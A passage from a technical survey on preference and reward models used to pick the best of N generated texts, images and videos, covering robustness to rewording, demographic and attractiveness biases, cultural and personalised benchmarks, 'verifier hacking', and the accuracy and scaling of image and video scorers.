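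### Sensitivity to rewording

Preference models can also change their rankings when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered examples from the original RewardBench in 28 ways, such as paraphrasing, adding typing errors and putting spaces around punctuation. They applied most of the changes to both answers in a pair, so the better answer should still have won. All ten models they tested, including three judge models, lost accuracy. The scalar model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

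Some of the loss came from a flaw in the benchmark. In its maths problems, the final result appeared in a box in every correct answer and under an "Answer" heading in every wrong one. Swapping the two formats could reduce a model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so the original figure partly measured how well the model recognised the format.

To make a preference model less sensitive, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues trained one on graded answers and their paraphrases with the loss

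(score − human grade)² + α·(score − score of the paraphrase)²

The second term penalises any difference between the scores of two versions of the same answer. With α = 10, the changes lowered accuracy on ordinary chat examples by 7.9 percentage points, compared with 15.3 for a model trained without the term. The improvement extended to changes quite unlike paraphrasing. Accuracy on the unaltered chat examples fell from 93.6% to 90.5%, perhaps because the new model relied less on accidental cues in the benchmark.

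The more robust preference model also selected better answers. The team used both models for best-of-64 sampling and for choosing training data, and a judge model consistently favoured the robust model's results, in up to 59% of comparisons. The gain is modest, and the judge was the same Llama model that wrote the paraphrases, so human ratings would be stronger evidence.

### Faces, skin colour and sex in image scores

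Image preference models also have biases, such as favouring one polished look. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that scores from four of them (PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3) rise with the attractiveness of the face shown. The effect persisted when the researchers changed the caption. If a prompt asks for an ordinary-looking person, best-of-N with such a score would tend to return the most conventionally attractive candidate.

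A fifth model, ImageReward, showed the weakest effect, which disappeared when a language model wrote the captions. The researchers point out that its raters' instructions put the least emphasis on personal or aesthetic taste. The bias may therefore depend partly on what developers ask raters to judge.

Scores also differ by race and sex. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) compared pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender presentation of the person shown. Every preference model tested consistently favoured some groups, and HPS and ImageReward generally ranked pictures of White people highest. The paper then used ReNO, which repeatedly adjusts a picture's starting noise to raise its score. With HPS and ImageReward, pictures of people from varied backgrounds converged on White subjects. Exposed skin increased the most with PickScore.

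Even a small bias can matter in best-of-N, although it searches less hard than ReNO. Suppose one picture in ten shows a person from a certain group, and the preference model scores these pictures 0.3 standard deviations lower than others that are equally good. Under the normal model, best-of-4 returns a picture from that group about 7% of the time, and best-of-64 about 5%. Best-of-64 therefore halves the group's share, although no single comparison would look unfair.

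Measuring ethnic or gender bias in a preference model requires pictures that differ only in the person's ethnicity or gender. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) sets out a test with prompts that keep the activity the same, such as baking, and vary only those two traits. The pictures may still differ in quality, because a generator may draw some groups less well than others. A lower score could then reflect a worse picture instead of a bias in the preference model.

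### Whose preferences the score predicts

Whether a feature is irrelevant can depend on the reader. A long answer may help a beginner but seem padded to an expert, and an answer that suits one country may be wrong in another.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures, each with its own language. The scorer must pick the culturally appropriate answer from four. The best average accuracy was 76.5%, from a large Qwen3 model used as a judge, and the best scalar preference model reached 73.0%. Accuracy varied widely between languages. One 70-billion-parameter preference model scored 77.5% in English, the highest of the ten leading models, but 64.3% in Vietnamese, the lowest of the ten. Questions about values were the hardest and safety questions the easiest.

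The team then used each of 20 preference models to choose among 16 candidate answers per prompt on three other cultural tests. Models with higher scores on the new benchmark tended to select better answers, while scores on a multilingual benchmark translated from English only weakly predicted the results. GPT-4o graded the answers in two of the three tests, so those results partly reflect what GPT-4o learned about each culture.

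Zhang, Chen and colleagues edited answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture to test what affected the scores. Changing the cultural content had the largest effect on the best models' scores. Weaker models' scores changed more when the researchers translated the answer, rephrased it or removed the name of the culture, so these models were too sensitive to wording and not sensitive enough to content.

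Preferences also differ between people within one culture. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For every question, a language model wrote one answer that met these wishes and another that ignored them. Human raters gave both kinds high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but for personal fit, the answers that met the user's wishes averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the others about 1.5.

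Without any information about the user, the best scorer, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly at most 75.9% of the time. It beat guessing partly because some personal wishes, such as a clear structure, are widely shared. The answers that ignored the user's wishes also scored slightly lower on general quality. When Gemini was given the list of the user's wishes, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%. This is an upper limit because the better answers had been written to match the same list.

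Ma and colleagues also tested whether the benchmark predicts how well a preference model selects answers for individual users. Six scalar models each chose among 16 answers from a small Qwen generator, and a judge model graded the chosen answers against the user's list. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, between benchmark accuracy and best-of-16 results was 0.26, compared with 0.09 for two older personal benchmarks.

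This result is too weak to support the team's claim that the benchmark is a reliable guide to selection. With only six models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. The figure also depends heavily on one model, InternLM2 1.8B, which was the least accurate on the benchmark but came second in best-of-16. Leaving it out raises the correlation to 0.70.

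### One averaged score or personal scores

The same experiment partly supports using a single averaged score. All six general preference models chose answers that fitted the individual user better than a single sample did, raising the average grade from 0.14 to between 0.18 and 0.23 on the judge's scale from 0 to 1. An averaged score also works for a new user with no history, and few users could supply the roughly 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' preference models needed to do much better than chance.

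Personal information can make a general preference model less accurate. When Ma and colleagues added a user's past questions to the input, accuracy fell, probably because the models had never learned to use such material. Training a separate model to turn those questions into a short list of what the user probably wants restored the lost accuracy, and often raised it above the level reached without any history. A model that learns from one user's approval may also learn to agree with that user's mistakes.

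The argument for personal scores is that best-of-N with an averaged score follows the majority's taste every time, as in the earlier example of short and long answers. People in the minority lose little when everyone wants much the same thing, such as a correct proof. They lose more with advice, stories and pictures, where a second-choice answer may be of little use to the person who asked.

Best-of-N can combine the two approaches by using a general preference model to remove the poor candidates, then a judge model given the user's stated wishes to choose among the rest. Asking users what they want also avoids inferring it from their history, the step where the tested methods lost most of their accuracy.

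## Selecting images

A diffusion model, the most common kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. To produce N candidates, the program runs the model on the same prompt from N different samples of noise. Many versions add no further randomness, so the prompt and starting noise determine the picture, and choosing the best picture amounts to choosing the best starting noise.

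Each denoising step takes at least one pass through the network. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used 30 passes per picture with FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter generator, so 96 candidates took 2,880 passes. Using all 2,880 on one picture would help little, because quality stops improving after a few dozen steps.

Other image generators work more like language models. Infinity, for example, builds an image in 13 stages, from coarse to fine, and samples tokens at each stage.

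### Preference models from HPS to HPSv3

Three preference models for pictures appeared within a few months in 2023. Wu, Sun and colleagues made HPS, a version of CLIP tuned on users' choices from a public chat server. The choices came from 2,659 users, many of them experienced at writing prompts. Given the two to four pictures a user had seen, HPS picked the user's choice 43.5% of the time, compared with 42.0% for human participants and 26.1% for random guessing. HPS gave more weight than the original CLIP to a picture's appearance and less to its match with the prompt.

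*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used rankings from trained annotators instead of users' choices. The annotators rated each picture for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the four to nine pictures for each prompt, producing 136,892 comparisons. The model starts from BLIP, an image-text model, and processes the prompt and picture together, whereas CLIP encodes them separately. This design mattered more than the amount of data, since a BLIP version trained on 1,000 prompts reached 63.1% accuracy, about the same as a CLIP version trained on 8,000.

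PickScore returned to CLIP and to users' own choices, but used far more choices. For *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues built a web app that showed users two pictures for each prompt. The user picked one or declared a tie, and the app replaced the rejected picture with a new one. They trained PickScore on 583,747 of these judgements from 4,375 people. The data also record who made each choice, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses them to fit separate preference models for 631 users.

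*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) changed both the pictures and the base model. The team collected 1.17 million comparisons covering 16 generators and about 58,000 real photographs. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, except for pairs taken from users' choices on the image service Midjourney. Annotators qualified by matching professional artists' judgements on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. The team built the scorer on Qwen2-VL, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model (a language model that also accepts pictures).

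HPSv3 predicts a normal distribution of scores for each picture instead of a single score. Training averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the two pictures' distributions, which lets the model represent uncertainty about pairs on which annotators disagree. This added little accuracy on the team's own test, where HPSv3 reached 76.9% and an otherwise identical version with single scores reached 76.3%. The choice of base model mattered more, as versions built on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL and on CLIP reached only 66.3% and 63.5%.

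### Accuracy and human agreement

Each model's accuracy on its own test is close to the rate at which people agree.

| Preference model | Built on | Accuracy on its own test | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | CLIP | 43.5% (one of up to four) | 42.0% |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 65.1% | 65.3% |
| PickScore | CLIP | 70.5% | 68.0% |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL 7B | 76.9% | 76.5% |

The last column gives agreement between annotators for ImageReward and HPSv3, but for HPS and PickScore it gives how often other people guessed the prompt author's choice without knowing what the author had in mind. Kirstain and colleagues describe PickScore as "superhuman" at this task, but its lead over the human experts is 2.5 points on a test of 500 examples, where the margin of error is up to four points. Their accuracy measure gives half a point when only the model or only the user declares a tie, so random guessing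 scores 56.8%.

Ma, Shui and colleagues compared the preference models on each other's tests. HPDv2 is an older set of comparisons, and HPDv3 is the new one.

| Preference model | ImageReward test | PickScore test | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 61.2% | 66.7% | 77.6% | 63.8% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

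The three models from 2023 are much less accurate on HPDv3, which includes pictures from newer generators, than on HPDv2. An old preference model may therefore be less accurate at selecting a new generator's pictures than its published figure suggests.

The test labels behind the 85.4% on HPDv2 probably combine several people's votes, which are easier to predict than one person's. The reported average agreement between annotators is 59.9%, which would limit accuracy in predicting one person's choices to about 72% at most. Selecting clear cases also makes choices easier to predict. For HPSv3's training data, the team kept only annotated pairs on which confidence in the annotators' choice exceeded 95%, so the model learned little from close calls.

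### Selection judged by people

Xu and colleagues tested ImageReward on prompts with 9, 25 or 64 existing pictures. Each scorer picked its top three, and three annotators ranked the selected pictures. On average, ImageReward's picks won 77.1% of comparisons with random picks and 69.3% of those with CLIP's picks.

Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 100 prompts by combining five starting noises with 20 versions of the prompt. Most versions added phrases such as "award-winning" to make the images more varied. Human judges then compared PickScore's choice with four alternatives.

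| Alternative to PickScore's choice | PickScore preferred |
|---|---|
| Random picture from the plain prompt | 71.4% |
| Random picture from the varied prompts | 82.0% |
| CLIP's choice from the 100 | 71.3% |
| Aesthetic predictor's choice from the 100 | 85.1% |

The aesthetic predictor, which estimates visual appeal without seeing the prompt, chose images that did no better against PickScore's choices than a random pick from the varied prompts. CLIP's choice from 100 images did no better than a single image from the plain prompt. With only 100 prompts, differences of a few points could be chance, but neither scorer showed signs of a large gain.

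The 82.0% figure agrees fairly well with the normal model used earlier to convert accuracy into gain. Under that model, a scorer whose choice from 100 candidates beats a random one 82% of the time has a pairwise accuracy of about 66%. PickScore's measured accuracy was slightly higher, at 70.5%, although the half points for ties inflate it.

Ma, Shui and colleagues tested a more elaborate procedure. For each prompt, a program uses the preference model to score four generators and chooses the one with the highest average. That generator produces a batch of pictures, and the program adds noise to the highest-scoring one and uses it as the starting point for the next batch. People preferred the results guided by HPSv3 to those guided by ImageReward in 87% of comparisons. Part of that lead may come from choosing a better generator, which plain best-of-N doesn't do.

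### Larger pools and weak scorers

An ideal test of selection has many pictures for each prompt, all from one generator and all labelled by people. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, built such a set with 550 prompts and 50 Stable Diffusion 2.1 pictures for each. Three annotators judged whether each picture matched its prompt. The table gives pairwise accuracy, the chance that a matching picture outscores a non-matching one for the same prompt.

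| Scorer | Varied prompts | Counting ("three deer") | Two objects ("a cat and a dog") |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.1% | 59.5% | 71.7% |
| BLIP-2 | 68.3% | 56.5% | 61.3% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% | 65.7% | 77.4% |
| PickScore | 74.7% | 73.1% | 78.5% |
| TextNorm | 78.8% | 80.7% | 84.4% |

CLIP and BLIP-2, which learned from pictures and captions rather than human ratings, were usually the least accurate. Accuracy also varied widely between prompts. Across 25 kinds of object, PickScore averaged 87% for prompts that asked for two and only 59% for prompts that asked for six. Its accuracy was 96% for two chairs but 18% for six, which means it usually scored wrong pictures of six chairs higher than correct ones. Each figure for chairs comes from only 50 pictures, and few of them may have shown six chairs.

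The team then used the scorers to choose the best of 16, 64 and 256 pictures. BLIP-2's choices got worse as the pool grew. Some of ImageReward's choices showed objects that were only partly visible, and some of CLIP's looked less realistic at larger N. This fits the theory that a larger pool does more harm when the scorer ranks badly, but the only evidence for a decline is sample pictures. The human judges compared the scorers with each other at each pool size and didn't measure how quality changed from 16 to 256.

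TextNorm measures whether a picture fits its prompt better than it fits similar prompts. In an invented example, the prompt is "two dogs". Picture A scores 2.0 for that prompt and 2.2 for "three dogs", and picture B scores 1.8 and 0.5. Selecting by the "two dogs" score alone returns A. TextNorm divides the exponential of each picture's "two dogs" score by the sum of the exponentials of its two scores. This gives 0.45 for A and 0.79 for B, so it returns B. Anything that raises a picture's score equally for every prompt, such as attractive lighting, cancels out.

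Human judges found that TextNorm's selections matched the prompt better than every other scorer's at all three pool sizes. Against ImageReward and PickScore, it won two to three times as often as it lost, with similar or slightly worse picture quality. The published version also combines ImageReward and PickScore, which accounts for much of its advantage. Averaged over all prompts, accuracy was 76.4% for PickScore alone, 78.0% when similar prompts were used for comparison, and 82.2% when ImageReward was also added. With random prompts instead of similar ones, accuracy fell to 64.1%.

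### Verifier hacking

Most image scorers measure only part of what people want. An aesthetic predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so it can give the highest score to a beautiful picture of a green door when the prompt asked for a blue one. CLIP measures how well a picture matches the text, so it can give the highest score to a cluttered or ugly picture that shows every object. Ma, Tong and colleagues use the term "verifier hacking" for selection that improves a quality the scorer measures but worsens one it doesn't.

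The experiment used FLUX.1-dev to generate 96 candidate images for each of 200 varied prompts, then selected among them with different scorers. Each row of the table shows a selection method, and the columns show the selected images' scores on each measure. The last column is an overall grade out of 100 from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which judged five aspects, including accuracy to the prompt and visual quality.

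| Selected by | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIP | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average rank of all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting for appearance lowered the CLIP score, and selecting by CLIP lowered the aesthetic score, but each fell by only about 2%. Gemini's overall grade rose with every scorer, so in this experiment verifier hacking made the gain smaller without making the pictures worse overall. No people judged the pictures, so this conclusion depends on how well Gemini's grades match human taste.

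The loss matters more when the task depends on details. On a benchmark that checks colours, shapes, positions and numbers of objects, choosing among 64 pictures with the aesthetic predictor lowered the results in five of six categories, with the texture score falling from 0.63 to 0.58. ImageReward gave the best results in all six. It beat the three-scorer average because the average includes the aesthetic predictor's scores. An ensemble therefore helps when everything its members measure is relevant to the task, and can hurt otherwise.

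Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, selected from up to 390 images generated by Infinity to see how the trade-off changes with N. The table shows their results with the aesthetic predictor.

| N | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 54 | 6.92 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 195 | 7.08 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
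| 390 | 7.19 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

Most of the damage had happened by N = 54, and increasing N sevenfold, to 390, added little. The aesthetic score grew about as fast as the normal model predicts. Compared with N = 54, the gain was 19% larger at N = 195 (predicted 20%) and 31% larger at N = 390 (predicted 30%).

Selection can also reduce variety. Ma, Tong and colleagues generated pictures of ImageNet categories, such as breeds of dog, and kept those that an image classifier recognised most confidently. The selected pictures were easier to recognise but less varied, because the classifier gives typical examples higher scores. A user who sees only one picture wouldn't notice the loss of variety. The preferences for attractive faces and certain skin colours described earlier can narrow a set of pictures in the same way.

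### Matching the scorer to the task

Riise and colleagues also measured how the choice of scorer affects results on different tasks. For each prompt, every scorer picked one of 195 pictures generated by Infinity, and automatic tools checked whether it matched the prompt. LLaVA-OneVision is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. The last column gives the time each scorer needed per picture.

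| Selected by | Colour | Shape | Position | Number | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.54 | – |
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 19 ms |
| CLIP | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 14 ms |
| ImageReward | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 25 ms |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 500 ms |

ImageReward was slightly better than LLaVA-OneVision for colour and shape and took a twentieth of the time. For the position of objects, ImageReward barely improved on generating a single picture, and only LLaVA-OneVision made a large difference. Infinity takes about 800 milliseconds to generate a picture, so generating 195 candidates one after another takes 156 seconds. Scoring them adds 5 seconds with ImageReward, a small preference model, and 98 seconds with LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model.

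Another drawback of LLaVA-OneVision is that it only answers yes or no, so many of the 195 pictures get the same answer. In a later experiment, the team used ImageReward to break the ties. The larger model checks the content, and the preference model chooses among the pictures that pass.

A small generator with selection can sometimes replace a large one without it. Ma, Tong and colleagues generated pictures with PixArt-Σ, a much smaller generator than FLUX.1-dev, and selected among them by their average rank across three scorers. Generating and selecting a picture this way took about a tenth of the computation FLUX needs for one picture. With Gemini as the grader, the selected pictures scored 85.6, compared with 84.3 for single FLUX pictures. The small generator has to be fairly good already, since selection couldn't make up for a generator that started far behind in tests with ImageNet categories.

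### Larger preference models and written reasons

In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied how selection improves with the size of the preference model. They trained versions with 1 to 26 billion parameters and used them with ByteDance's image generator, Seedream 3.0. People checked whether the images for 240 prompts showed the elements the prompts described. The team also measured the preference models' accuracy on comparisons like those in the training data and on comparisons from public data sets.

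| Size of preference model | Accuracy, familiar data | Accuracy, public data | Prompt match with selection | Prompt match after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 75.1 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 76.3 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 78.4 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 79.3 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 80.5 | 84.8 |

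Selection with the largest model raised the score by 6.4 points. The last column shows the generator's results after reinforcement learning against the preference model. Selection raised the score more than this training did with the two smallest preference models, and less with the three largest. The comparison isn't exact, because selection used a faster version of the preference model that judges one picture at a time. The score also measures only how well the picture matches the prompt, so it would not reflect a loss of visual quality.

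Across the five sizes, the correlation with the selection results is 0.83 for accuracy on public data and 0.80 for accuracy on familiar data. The team concludes that accuracy on public data predicts the final result better, but the evidence for this is weak.

HPSv3 and VisionReward, another scalar model, each add a layer to a vision-language model to output a numerical score. RewardDance argues that this suits a vision-language model badly, because its original training taught it to predict words. Wu, Gao and colleagues instead show the model two pictures, ask whether the second is better than the first, and use the probability of the word "yes" as the score. They also trained a version on a stronger model's written reasons for each verdict.

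They compared these designs by training Seedream against 8-billion-parameter versions of each:

| Design | Prompt match after training |
|---|---|
| Number from an added layer | 80.7 |
| Probability of "yes", one picture | 81.0 |
| Probability of "yes", compared with a reference picture | 81.6 |
| The same, also trained on written reasons | 83.6 |

Replacing the number with the probability of "yes" made little difference, while training on written reasons added 2.0 points. The reasons add no computation at scoring time because the verdict comes before the explanation in the team's format, so the program can read the probability of "yes" and stop. The model seems to benefit from learning to explain its verdicts even when it doesn't write the explanation. These results come from reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether written reasons improve best-of-N. If a model had to write its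 reasons before each verdict, scoring could easily take more computation than generating the pictures.

The ability to take two pictures as input is more clearly useful for image editing. A good edit makes the requested change and leaves the rest of the picture alone, so a scorer needs the original picture as well as the edited one. HPS, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv3 take only the prompt and one picture, so they can't detect whether an edit has also altered a face or a background.

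### Scoring unfinished pictures

A diffusion model can predict the finished picture at any step, so scoring candidates early could save much of the computation needed to generate them. Xu and colleagues scored such predictions over a 40-step run with one example prompt. Every candidate received a low ImageReward score until step 15. Good candidates began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, but the scores reliably separated good from bad only after step 30.

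Scoring 64 candidates at step 30 and finishing only the best takes 1,930 denoising steps instead of 2,560, a saving of 25%. Discarding the rest at step 15 would save more than 60%, but ImageReward's scores at that point carry almost no information. Choosing among the starting noises before any denoising would eliminate nearly all the steps, but it would require a scorer trained for that purpose, since ImageReward learned from finished pictures.

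Ma, Tong and colleagues tried two methods that use scores to guide the search. One starts from random noise, tries similar noises and moves to the best. The other scores partly finished pictures, keeps the most promising, adds some noise to them and continues. With the three-scorer average and the same number of passes, Gemini's grades for these methods were 87.3 and 86.8, compared with 88.2 for plain best-of-96. Plain best-of-N also had the highest grade with each of the other scorers. The guided methods explore a narrower range of pictures. This makes their scores rise more slowly, but it also preserved more variety in the ImageNet tests. RewardDance's selection results come from the second method, so they don't show what plain best-of-N would have achieved with the same preference models.

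Guided search worked better with Infinity, because pictures with the same early stages can share the computation for them. Riise and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the few best beginnings at each stage and tries several continuations of each. It scores finished pictures, so it avoids having to judge blurry ones. To score 195 pictures, beam search took 1,365 passes, compared with 2,535 for plain best-of-N. With ImageReward as the scorer, it matched or beat plain best-of-N in all six categories of the benchmark for colours, shapes and positions.

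Making the candidates more varied helped beam search in some categories. Doubling Infinity's sampling temperature raised the score for the number of objects from 0.62 to 0.64, probably because more candidates contained the right number. For the position of objects, which ImageReward evaluates poorly, the score fell from 0.30 to 0.29.

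## Selecting video and sound

Best-of-N works the same way for video as for pictures, but a clip can fail in ways that no single frame shows. A falling ball can slow down before it lands, or a jacket can change colour as its wearer turns, even though each frame looks fine on its own. A video scorer therefore has to judge motion, consistency over time and physical plausibility, as well as appearance and how well the clip matches the prompt.

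Each candidate also takes far more computation, because most video diffusion models denoise all the frames of a clip together. *Test-Time Scaling for Video Diffusion Models via Diagnosis-Guided Candidate Recycling* (He, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter generator took 200 seconds on an Nvidia H100 processor to make one two-second clip. At that rate, best-of-64 would take more than three and a half hours. Experiments with video usually stop at 30 candidates or fewer, so ranking ordinary clips correctly matters more than avoiding errors among extremely high scores.

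### Separate ratings for picture, motion and prompt

In *VideoScore*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built an early preference model from 20 raters' marks on 33,600 clips from 11 generators. The raters separately marked picture quality, consistency over time, amount of motion, match with the prompt and factual consistency. The team added 4,000 real clips with top marks for all five. On test clips, the model's marks had an average rank correlation of 0.77 with the raters' marks, compared with 0.23 for GPT-4o, the best of the general models tested.

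The team also tested two simple measures that score a clip higher when neighbouring frames look alike. Both correlated at about 0.3 with human ratings of consistency, but at −0.34 and −0.38 with ratings of the amount of motion. Best-of-N with either measure would therefore tend to select clips with little motion.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, trained their preference model, VideoReward, on comparisons instead of marks. They generated 108,000 clips with 12 generators and formed 182,000 pairs. For each pair, annotators chose a winner or declared a tie separately on picture quality, motion and match with the prompt. VideoReward, built on a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model, scores each of these qualities separately. It computes the picture and motion scores before it reads the prompt, so the prompt's wording can't affect them.

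To learn from ties, the team used an extension of the Bradley-Terry model. If clips A and B have scores a and b, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred) = e^a / (e^a + θ·e^b)

The constant θ, which the team set to 5, controls how common ties are. Two clips with equal scores tie 67% of the time, and each wins 17% of the time. When the scores differ by 2, the better clip wins 60% of the time and ties 38% of the time. Training on ties stops the model from learning large score gaps between clips that people consider equally good.

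The team also built a benchmark, VideoGen-RewardBench, with 26,457 pairs of clips lasting four to six seconds. GenAI-Bench is older and uses clips of about two seconds, mostly from earlier generators. The table gives the pairwise accuracy, excluding ties, that Liu, Liu and colleagues measured.

| Preference model | GenAI-Bench | VideoGen-RewardBench, overall | Picture | Motion | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
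| VideoScore | 71.7% | 50.2% | 47.7% | 51.1% | 50.3% |
| VisionReward | 72.4% | 67.6% | 59.0% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| VideoReward | 72.9% | 73.6% | 75.7% | 74.7% | 72.2% |

VideoScore did no better than guessing on clips from newer generators, although it had appeared only seven months earlier. A developer who switches to a new video generator may therefore also need a new preference model.

VideoGen-RewardBench has about 12 clips per prompt from 12 generators, so nearly every pair must contain clips from different generators. VideoReward's 73.6% accuracy therefore probably overstates how well it selects among one generator's clips. If that accuracy did hold within one generator, the normal model would predict a gain of about 1.04 standard deviations from best-of-10. *RewardVerse* (2026) still uses the benchmark to test a newer video preference model.

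VideoScore2, the successor to VideoScore, writes an explanation before it gives its marks (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). For its dataset, 15 annotators marked 27,168 clips from 1 to 5 for picture quality, match with the prompt and physical or common-sense consistency. They also wrote short comments, which Claude expanded into full explanations with its own marks. If Claude's mark differed from the annotator's by two points, the team averaged them. They did this for 14% of the marks in a sample of 4,951 clips, so the training data reflect Claude's opinions as well as the annotators'. On its own test, VideoScore2 gave exactly the right mark 44% of the time and came within one point 91% of the time. Exact marks matter little for selection, but writing an explanation for every candidate takes more computation.

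VideoReward and VideoScore2 both sample only two frames per second, so neither can penalise a flicker that lasts a tenth of a second and falls between those frames.

### Pass-or-fail labels in SoliReward

Video raters can often give the same marks without sharing a standard. In a 100-clip trial for VideoScore, raters' marks for picture quality matched 79% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09.

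In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this noise by giving annotators the simpler task of watching one clip at a time and deciding whether it passed or failed on a single quality: deformed subjects, physical plausibility or match with the prompt. The team labelled 250,000 clips from its own generators for training, and 50,000 from other generators, including Veo 3 and Wan, to test the model on unfamiliar material.

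In a test with five annotators, agreement was 77% for pass-or-fail labels and 55% for comparisons between two clips. Part of this difference arises because the comparisons had more possible answers, so annotators were less likely to agree by chance. The kappa values, 0.49 and 0.35, imply chance agreement of about 55% for pass-or-fail labels and 30% for comparisons. After correcting for chance, pass-or-fail labels were still more consistent, but by less than the raw percentages suggest.

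SoliReward turns the labels into pairs by treating every clip that passed as better than every clip that failed, even if the two had different prompts. It can therefore use prompts with only one clip. The pairs also determine how scores for different prompts relate to each other, which comparisons within a single prompt cannot do. Accuracy was about the same as with pairs from the same prompt.

The training data also include 150,000 pairs in which both clips passed. For these pairs, the target is a 50% chance of either clip winning, so the loss is smallest when the scores are equal (0.69, compared with 1.13 for a gap of 2). This discourages the model from giving a few passing clips extreme scores because of some irrelevant feature. The data exclude pairs in which both clips failed, because one failure can be much worse than another.

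Adding these tied pairs raised accuracy only from 77.6% to 78.3%, but it made a larger difference when Lian and colleagues trained a generator by reinforcement learning. On an automatic test of how realistic people look, the generator scored 0.843 before training, 0.869 after training with the ordinary loss and 0.900 with the tied pairs. They did not test best-of-N, where the effect could differ. In Yano and colleagues' analysis, if good outputs have a narrower spread of scores than bad ones, best-of-N eventually favours the bad ones as N grows. This risk is probably remote for video, since the crossover is at about 650 clips if the average scores differ by 3.6 and the spreads by 1.

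The team trained the model at three sizes. The margin in the table is the average difference in score between clips that passed and clips that failed.

| Quality | Parameters | Accuracy, familiar clips | Margin, familiar clips | Accuracy, unfamiliar clips | Margin, unfamiliar clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics and deformity | 1 billion | 76.3% | 3.10 | 77.7% | 2.95 |
| | 8 billion | 78.5% | 3.60 | 81.4% | 5.51 |
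| | 14 billion | 78.6% | 3.69 | 81.7% | 5.19 |
| Prompt match | 1 billion | 77.5% | 2.08 | 58.5% | 0.33 |
| | 8 billion | 79.0% | 2.11 | 63.5% | 0.92 |
| | 14 billion | 78.8% | 2.15 | 65.3% | 0.71 |

Increasing the model's size from 1 to 8 billion parameters raised accuracy on unfamiliar clips by 3.8 points for physics and deformity and 5.0 points for prompt match. Increasing it from 8 to 14 billion added only 0.3 and 1.8 points, and the margins on unfamiliar clips fell. Lian and colleagues suggest that the largest model may be overfitting and need more data. RewardDance's results for images kept improving up to 26 billion parameters.

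Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the smaller margins aren't evidence that the 14-billion-parameter model selects worse. Its accuracy on unfamiliar clips was slightly higher than the 8-billion-parameter model's, but the gain is too small to be sure of. Elsewhere, the paper reports 80.1% and 60.3% on unfamiliar clips for what appears to be the same 8-billion-parameter model, and these figures differ from those in the table by more than that gain.

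The definition of a good clip also affects the comparison with other preference models. On SoliReward's unfamiliar clips, VideoReward's accuracy was 71.6% for physics and deformity but only 49.1% for prompt match. Its prompt-match accuracy on its own benchmark was 72.2%.

### Choosing among up to 30 clips

In *Video-T1*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested plain best-of-N with six generators and up to 30 candidates. They selected clips using VideoScore, VisionReward, the general video-language model VideoLLaMA3, or a weighted average of the candidates' ranks under all three. They then graded the selected clips with VBench, a set of automatic measures covering 16 aspects of a video. VBench scores rose with N for every generator and then levelled off, and combining the scorers gave further gains.

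The table shows VBench scores out of 100 for three generators, before and after selection. Each score after selection is the better of the results from plain best-of-N and, where the generator allows it, a search described below that uses less compute.

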